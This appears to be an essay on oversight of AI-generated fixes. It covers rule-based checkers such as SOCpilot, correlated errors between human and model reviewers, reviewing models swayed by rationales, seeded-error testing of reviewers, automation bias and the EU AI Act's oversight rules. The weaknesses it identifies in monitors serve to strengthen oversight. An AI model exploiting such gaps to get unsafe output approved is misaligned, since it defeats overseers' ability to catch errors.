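Some suggestions break a rule that an ordinary program can check. In *SOCpilot*, Barbieri, Vaz de Meneses and colleagues (2026) tested such a program on plans for responding to cyberattacks. They had two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, draft a plan for each of 200 real incidents from a security operations centre in the financial sector. A plan could combine five actions: collecting evidence, isolating a computer, resetting administrators' passwords, blocking an outside address and restoring a computer to service.

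The program can add a required action that a plan omits and put evidence collection before a restoration. It also deletes any isolation or restoration that has no recorded approval. If a plan only restores a computer, the program adds evidence collection and then deletes the restoration. The same plan always gets the same result, and the program records which rule it applied.

Each model drafted its plans twice, once with the rules in its instructions and once without. Including the rules reduced the share of GPT-5.2's plans with a violation from 54% to 47%, but raised the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 36% to 87%. A model's plan therefore still needs checking even when the model has been given the rules. Across 800 plans, the program deleted 466 actions (431 restorations and 35 isolations).

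Barbieri and colleagues report that these deletions never removed a step that human analysts had taken in the same incident. This is limited evidence, because the analysts' records contained no restorations. The analysts' plans had no violations, but the researchers had no approval logs and inferred the analysts' approvals from the type of task.

Nobody established that any of the 466 actions would have done harm. They lacked a recorded approval, which is normal for a proposal that no supervisor has seen yet. The program can also keep such an action and mark it for a person to decide on. This option seems better suited to human review, because a reviewer can't authorise a restoration that the program has already deleted.

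Fixed rules also can't detect a wrong diagnosis. The program would pass a plan to isolate the wrong server if the plan had been approved. It let through 90 proposals to block an outside address that the analysts had not blocked, because no rule covered blocking. The rules on compulsory actions and the order of steps had no effect in these incidents, so the experiment provides evidence only about missing approvals.

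### A second reviewer who starts afresh

If one reviewer misses 40% of bad fixes, two reviewers whose errors are independent should both miss 16% (0.4 × 0.4). Real reviewers tend to miss the same fixes, so a second reviewer helps less than this. Suppose half of the bad fixes are obvious and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reviewer misses 70%. Each reviewer still misses 40% overall, but both miss 1% of the obvious fixes and 49% of the subtle ones, or 25% of the total.

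Even that figure holds only if the second reviewer decides without knowing the first verdict. A reviewer who sees that a colleague has approved a fix has an anchor for their own judgement and a reason to think the checking is finished. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes diffusion of responsibility, in which people who share a task feel less responsible for it. In the checking rule, every extra signature may lower *L*, the loss each reviewer expects from a bad fix.

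Working side by side doesn't seem to make people much better at catching automation's mistakes. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were as likely as individuals to follow the automation's wrong instructions and to miss events it had not announced. The crew members worked together, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from separate judgements.

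When two people review a fix, an organisation can hide the first verdict until the second reviewer has recorded theirs, and send disagreements to a third person. If it instead lets either reviewer block a fix, it will reject more good fixes. Two reviewers who each refuse 5% of good fixes at random would together block nearly 10%. A second review also doubles the reviewing time, which is easier to justify for a fix that nobody can undo.

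### Models that review other models

A second language model costs much less than a second engineer and may catch more problems. In Anthropic's coding study, the company's automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands that human testers approved.

But two models can make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A reviewing model from another supplier may therefore be less independent than it seems.

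Text can also sway a reviewing model, as explanations swayed the models that judged electricity forecasts. A developer can reduce this risk by withholding the rationale and giving the reviewing model the original logs, preferably with tools to run its own test.

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) objects that a probabilistic checker must itself be verified, so a person who relies on it approves something that nobody has reviewed. Barbieri and colleagues chose fixed rules over a reviewing model for a related reason, that a model's verdicts can vary and are harder to audit. Naito's objection is a good argument against trusting an untested checker, but human reviewers are fallible too, and their verdicts are still useful. An organisation can test a reviewing model on thousands of known errors in a day, which it couldn't do with an engineer. But the test covers only the kinds of error it includes,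 and a model can't take responsibility for an approval.

### Seeded errors and the airport example

Airports have tested reviewers with seeded errors for many years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to raise an alarm, the machine reveals that the threat was artificial, so the screener gets immediate feedback. Security managers also learn how often each screener finds a threat, which they could not learn from real bombs because those are far too rare.

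A company could place wrong patches among an AI system's real ones in the same way, provided that approval of a seeded patch never makes it take effect. To estimate a reviewer's catch rate within a margin *m* at the usual 95% confidence level, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² · *p* · (1 − *p*) / *m*²

seeded errors, where *p* is now the share of them that the reviewer catches. With *p* unknown, the safe assumption is 50%, which gives the largest number. For a margin of ten percentage points,

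*n* = 3.84 · 0.25 / 0.01 ≈ 96

| Purpose | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| Catch rate within 10 points, true rate near 50% | about 96 |
| Catch rate within 10 points, true rate near 80% | about 61 |
| Catch rate within 5 points, true rate near 50% | about 384 |
| Difference between two reviewers within 10 points, rates near 50% | about 192 for each |

A reviewer who sees 50 suggestions a day, one of them seeded, would need more than four months to review 96 seeded ones. At five minutes each, the reviewer would spend eight hours on fixes that nobody intended to use. Ten reviewers could reach 96 in about two weeks, but the result would describe the team's average and could hide one person who approves everything. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) reached a similar conclusion about airports in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, and recommend combining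 enough data for each screener and using a large, representative library of threats.

An organisation needs fewer seeds to recognise plain rubber-stamping. A reviewer who refuses 3% of suggestions at random has only about a 2% chance of catching three or more of 20 seeds. Someone who catches 12 is clearly doing more than that. The organisation must also count refusals of good fixes, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

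Planting wrong suggestions to measure reviewers' catch rate also changes their work, because errors become more common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If 0.2% of a system's suggestions are wrong and the organisation plants another 1%, reviewers see six times as many errors and may stay more alert. If they do, the measured catch rate applies only while the planting continues.

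The weak point of seeded patches is realism. If they all delete a database or come from the same template, an engineer can quickly learn to recognise them, and the measured catch rate will then be much higher than the rate for real bad fixes. The best new seeds are based on bad fixes that reviewers have approved, with the details changed.

### Accountability and outcomes

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) tested the effect of holding people accountable, again with a simulated flight task. Participants made fewer errors of omission and commission when they expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This fits the checking rule, because having to explain a bad approval raises *L*.

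However, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability did not significantly change how professional pilots performed. Pilots who said they already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. This link was found only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. Still, reminding professionals that they are accountable may help little if they already answer for their work.

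What reviewers have to justify probably also affects how carefully they review. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded in their research review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, that people think more carefully when they must justify how they reached a decision than when they must justify its result. Results are also a poor measure of a reviewer's care, because if 98% of fixes are right, a careless approval usually turns out well and a careful one sometimes turns out badly. Whatever the result, a manager could ask which log entry the reviewer checked.

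Organisations still need to track how fixes turn out, because feedback changes whom people trust and few reviewers get it unless someone provides it. If 1% of approved fixes are wrong, an audit of 100 chosen at random will find one on average. That is too few to measure any reviewer's catch rate, but each real error can be a model for the errors planted to test reviewers. The audit should also cover refused fixes, perhaps by running them in a simulator, so that the organisation learns about good fixes its reviewers turned away as well as bad ones they approved.

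### Workload and loss of skill

Naito expresses the limit on review as

*V* · *L* ≤ *C*

where *V* is now the number of items, *L* the time each needs (not the loss in the checking rule) and *C* the reviewers' available time. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the point at which it exceeds their time by only 2.6 years. Naito is concerned with patent offices and courts, where anyone can submit AI-written documents. A company that runs its own repair system can limit how many suggestions it makes, so the growth is not beyond its control.

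Naito also cites research on American patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. This is good evidence that having less time makes professionals more lenient, though the research did not involve AI.

Being busy may matter less than having too little time per item. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, a 2019 review, reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when the system has usually been reliable and they are doing several tasks at once near the end of a shift. But in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with medical students, neither interruptions nor more complex cases significantly increased the errors caused by wrong computer advice. The students were not at the end of a long shift.

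People may also lose skill when a machine does most of the work. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres began using AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

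The study was observational, and critics doubt that lost skill explains the fall. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. The two periods also involved different patients. Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it before, which suggests that something besides dependence on the AI had changed. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to lose a skill, though it may be long enough to get used to waiting for the AI to highlight an area.

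*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece, proposes that people who oversee AI should regularly work without it, as pilots practise flying by hand. It doesn't test the idea, but the proposal is sensible for reviewers who must find their own remedy after refusing a fix. Judge-first review gives some of this practice during ordinary work. Leaving easy cases to the AI reduces it, and a new engineer who sees only the harder cases may never learn what a normal fault looks like.

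### What the law asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this two-person check for police, migration, border and asylum authorities where they consider it disproportionate.

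Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that date.

| Systems | When Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
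| Most high-risk systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| High-risk systems already in use and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The delay is partly due to late technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development.

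Many repair systems may fall outside Article 14. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists AI safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk. But under the 2026 regulation, a system has a safety function only if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Tools meant solely to assist users or improve performance don't count. A grid assistant that its supplier describes as a tool for saving operators time might therefore fall outside the rules. An assistant that patches an online shop would normally not be high-risk either.

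Where Article 14 does apply, the awareness of automation bias it requires may not help much, since Skitka's students followed most wrong instructions despite a warning. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act focuses on suppliers and does too little about how design and context cause the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but an "accept all" button or a quota of 400 suggestions a day may have more effect on what reviewers catch.

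The EU's data protection law (GDPR) already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. As the World Economic Forum's article notes, regulators do not accept a token human check as a way around this restriction. The reviewer needs the authority to change the decision and enough knowledge to judge it. The restriction protects loan applicants whom an algorithm rejects, but most repairs to software or power lines are not decisions about a particular person.

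### Can an oversight requirement do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green cites evidence that people usually can't do what these policies expect of them. He argues that requiring oversight makes a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use, and that when it does harm, the blame tends to fall on the front-line worker who approved the decision instead of the officials who bought the system.

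Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and could reject it.

One reply is that imperfect oversight can still be better than none. A reviewer who catches a quarter of the bad fixes prevents harm, and one who can reverse a decision can help a person the system has wronged, whatever the average catch rate. Green's proposal allows for such reviewers, but would require the agency to show that they do catch a quarter. The reply is harder to defend when the system would never have gone into use without the promise of review. If such a system makes 100 bad decisions a year and reviewers stop 25, the promise of review has resulted in the other 75 taking effect.

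Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable and proposes treating them as democracies have long treated fallible officials. Democracies build distrust into their institutions, for example through collective decisions and duties to give reasons. This approach is compatible with much of what Green wants. The main difference is that Green puts more emphasis on whether the algorithm should be used at all.

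Another objection is that evidence takes time and money to collect, and in the meantime the agency continues with the old procedure, which may be worse than the algorithm with weak review. This objection is stronger for a small council than for a national grid operator. Before the assistant went live, a grid operator could test its control-room staff in a simulator on 96 switching plans with deliberate errors, and publish how many they approved.
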